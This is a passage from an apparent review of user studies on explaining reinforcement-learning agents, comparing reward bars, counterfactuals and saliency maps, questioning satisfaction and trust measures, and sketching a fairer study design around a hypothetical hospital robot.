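| Huber, third study | Select the object that matters most | Counterfactuals | They show which objects would have to change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Predict the effect of a change | Causal diagrams | The arrows show such effects |

The question people are asked about the hospital robot could change which explanation helps them. Reward bars would help them judge whether the robot gives more weight to deliveries or to avoiding falls, while a saliency map of the wet floor would not. But the bars could mislead people choosing the better of two robots. A robot that has not yet fallen would predict no falls, so its bars would look reassuring even if it fell later. Clips of those later falls would show people the risk.

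Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have favored reward bars. Huber goes further, concluding from the three studies that explanations built into an agent, such as reward bars, should be preferred to those added after training. People achieved 60% of the maximum score with reward bars, 50% with counterfactuals and 37% with saliency maps. But these percentages come from different questions with different marking schemes, and the saliency maps appeared on videos while the other two appeared on still images. Ranking the three would require a single study that compares them all.

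### Satisfaction, trust and correct answers

People's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to whether it helped them. In Huber's third study, people without counterfactuals understood the agents least but were the most satisfied, rating their explanations 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 among people who saw the older kind of counterfactual. Some participants complained about visual glitches in the counterfactuals. In Septon and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study, people with reward bars did far better than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos, but both groups were about equally satisfied.

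Huber suggests that this happens partly because each person sees only one kind of explanation, so people who are shown counterfactuals notice the faults in them, and the others don't know what they are missing.

Trust is harder to measure, because more trust is better only if the agent deserves it. Zhang and colleagues' experts rated the local diagrams at least 4 out of 5 on every question about trust, but they gave no trust ratings for the condition without diagrams, so the two can't be compared. Huber measured whether people's trust was appropriate by asking them to choose an agent for a particular job and checking their choices against the agents' actual results.

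Understanding an agent did not reliably help people choose between agents. Counterfactuals doubled the score for identifying what mattered to each agent, but they didn't help people choose the agent that would survive longer or score more. To choose well, people also had to know the game. An aggressive agent can eat ghosts and outscore one that survives longer, though many people assume that longer survival means a higher score. In Gajcin and Dusparic's study of RACCER, people's predictions also improved, but their choices between agents did not.

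Gyevnar and Towers argue for measures based on what people do, such as whether they can find a fault in an agent or work with it successfully. Such results are easier to reproduce and compare than opinions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses another such task, in which people identify an agent's goal. Gyevnar and Towers see people's ratings of explanations as complementary to these measures. A hospital manager who finds an explanation tiresome may stop reading it, even if it is accurate.

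The word "objective" can be confusing here. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for tests that involve only the agent's actions and rewards, not people, and argues that such tests avoid human bias. These tests can help show whether an explanation is faithful, but not whether anyone understood it.

### A fair comparison of the three targets

Most of these studies used arcade games or small grids, and their participants had little to lose from a mistake. Many people already know Ms. Pac-Man, so their predictions reflect both what they learned about the agent and what they would do themselves. Narayan avoided this by replacing mud and recharging stations with plain coloured shapes, and was also the only one to test people again on another day. None of these studies tested whether people can use a readable surrogate policy, trace an agent's habit to its training data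 or judge a language-model agent from its written reasoning.

A fair study would show four groups the same agent for the same length of time. One group would see only ordinary clips. The others would see the same clips with an explanation of single actions, of the policy or of the value estimates, all in the same format. Every group would then answer all three kinds of question, and the correct answers would come from experiments on the agent, not from the explanations. For the hospital robot, the questions might be:

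| Target | Question | How to find the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Would it have turned the other way if the floor had been dry? | Dry the floor in a simulation and run the policy again |
| Policy | On how many of its next 100 trips will it cross a wet floor? | Simulate many trips |
| Value estimate | Which route does it overrate? | Compare its estimates with the average returns it actually gets |

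People would probably do best on the question their explanation was meant to answer, so their results on the other questions would be more informative. If people who had seen only the policy explanation could predict single actions, that would support the view that explanations of actions can be derived from explanations of the policy. If people who had seen only value estimates could predict how often the robot crosses wet floors, that would support the view that explanations of the policy can be derived from explanations of value estimates. The researchers would need to run the study with both a Q-learning agent and an actor-critic agent, since only the first uses its value estimates to choose actions.

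They would also need many more participants. Huber calculated that 28 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people, about 112 per group or nearly 450 in total. The largest study described here had 159 participants.
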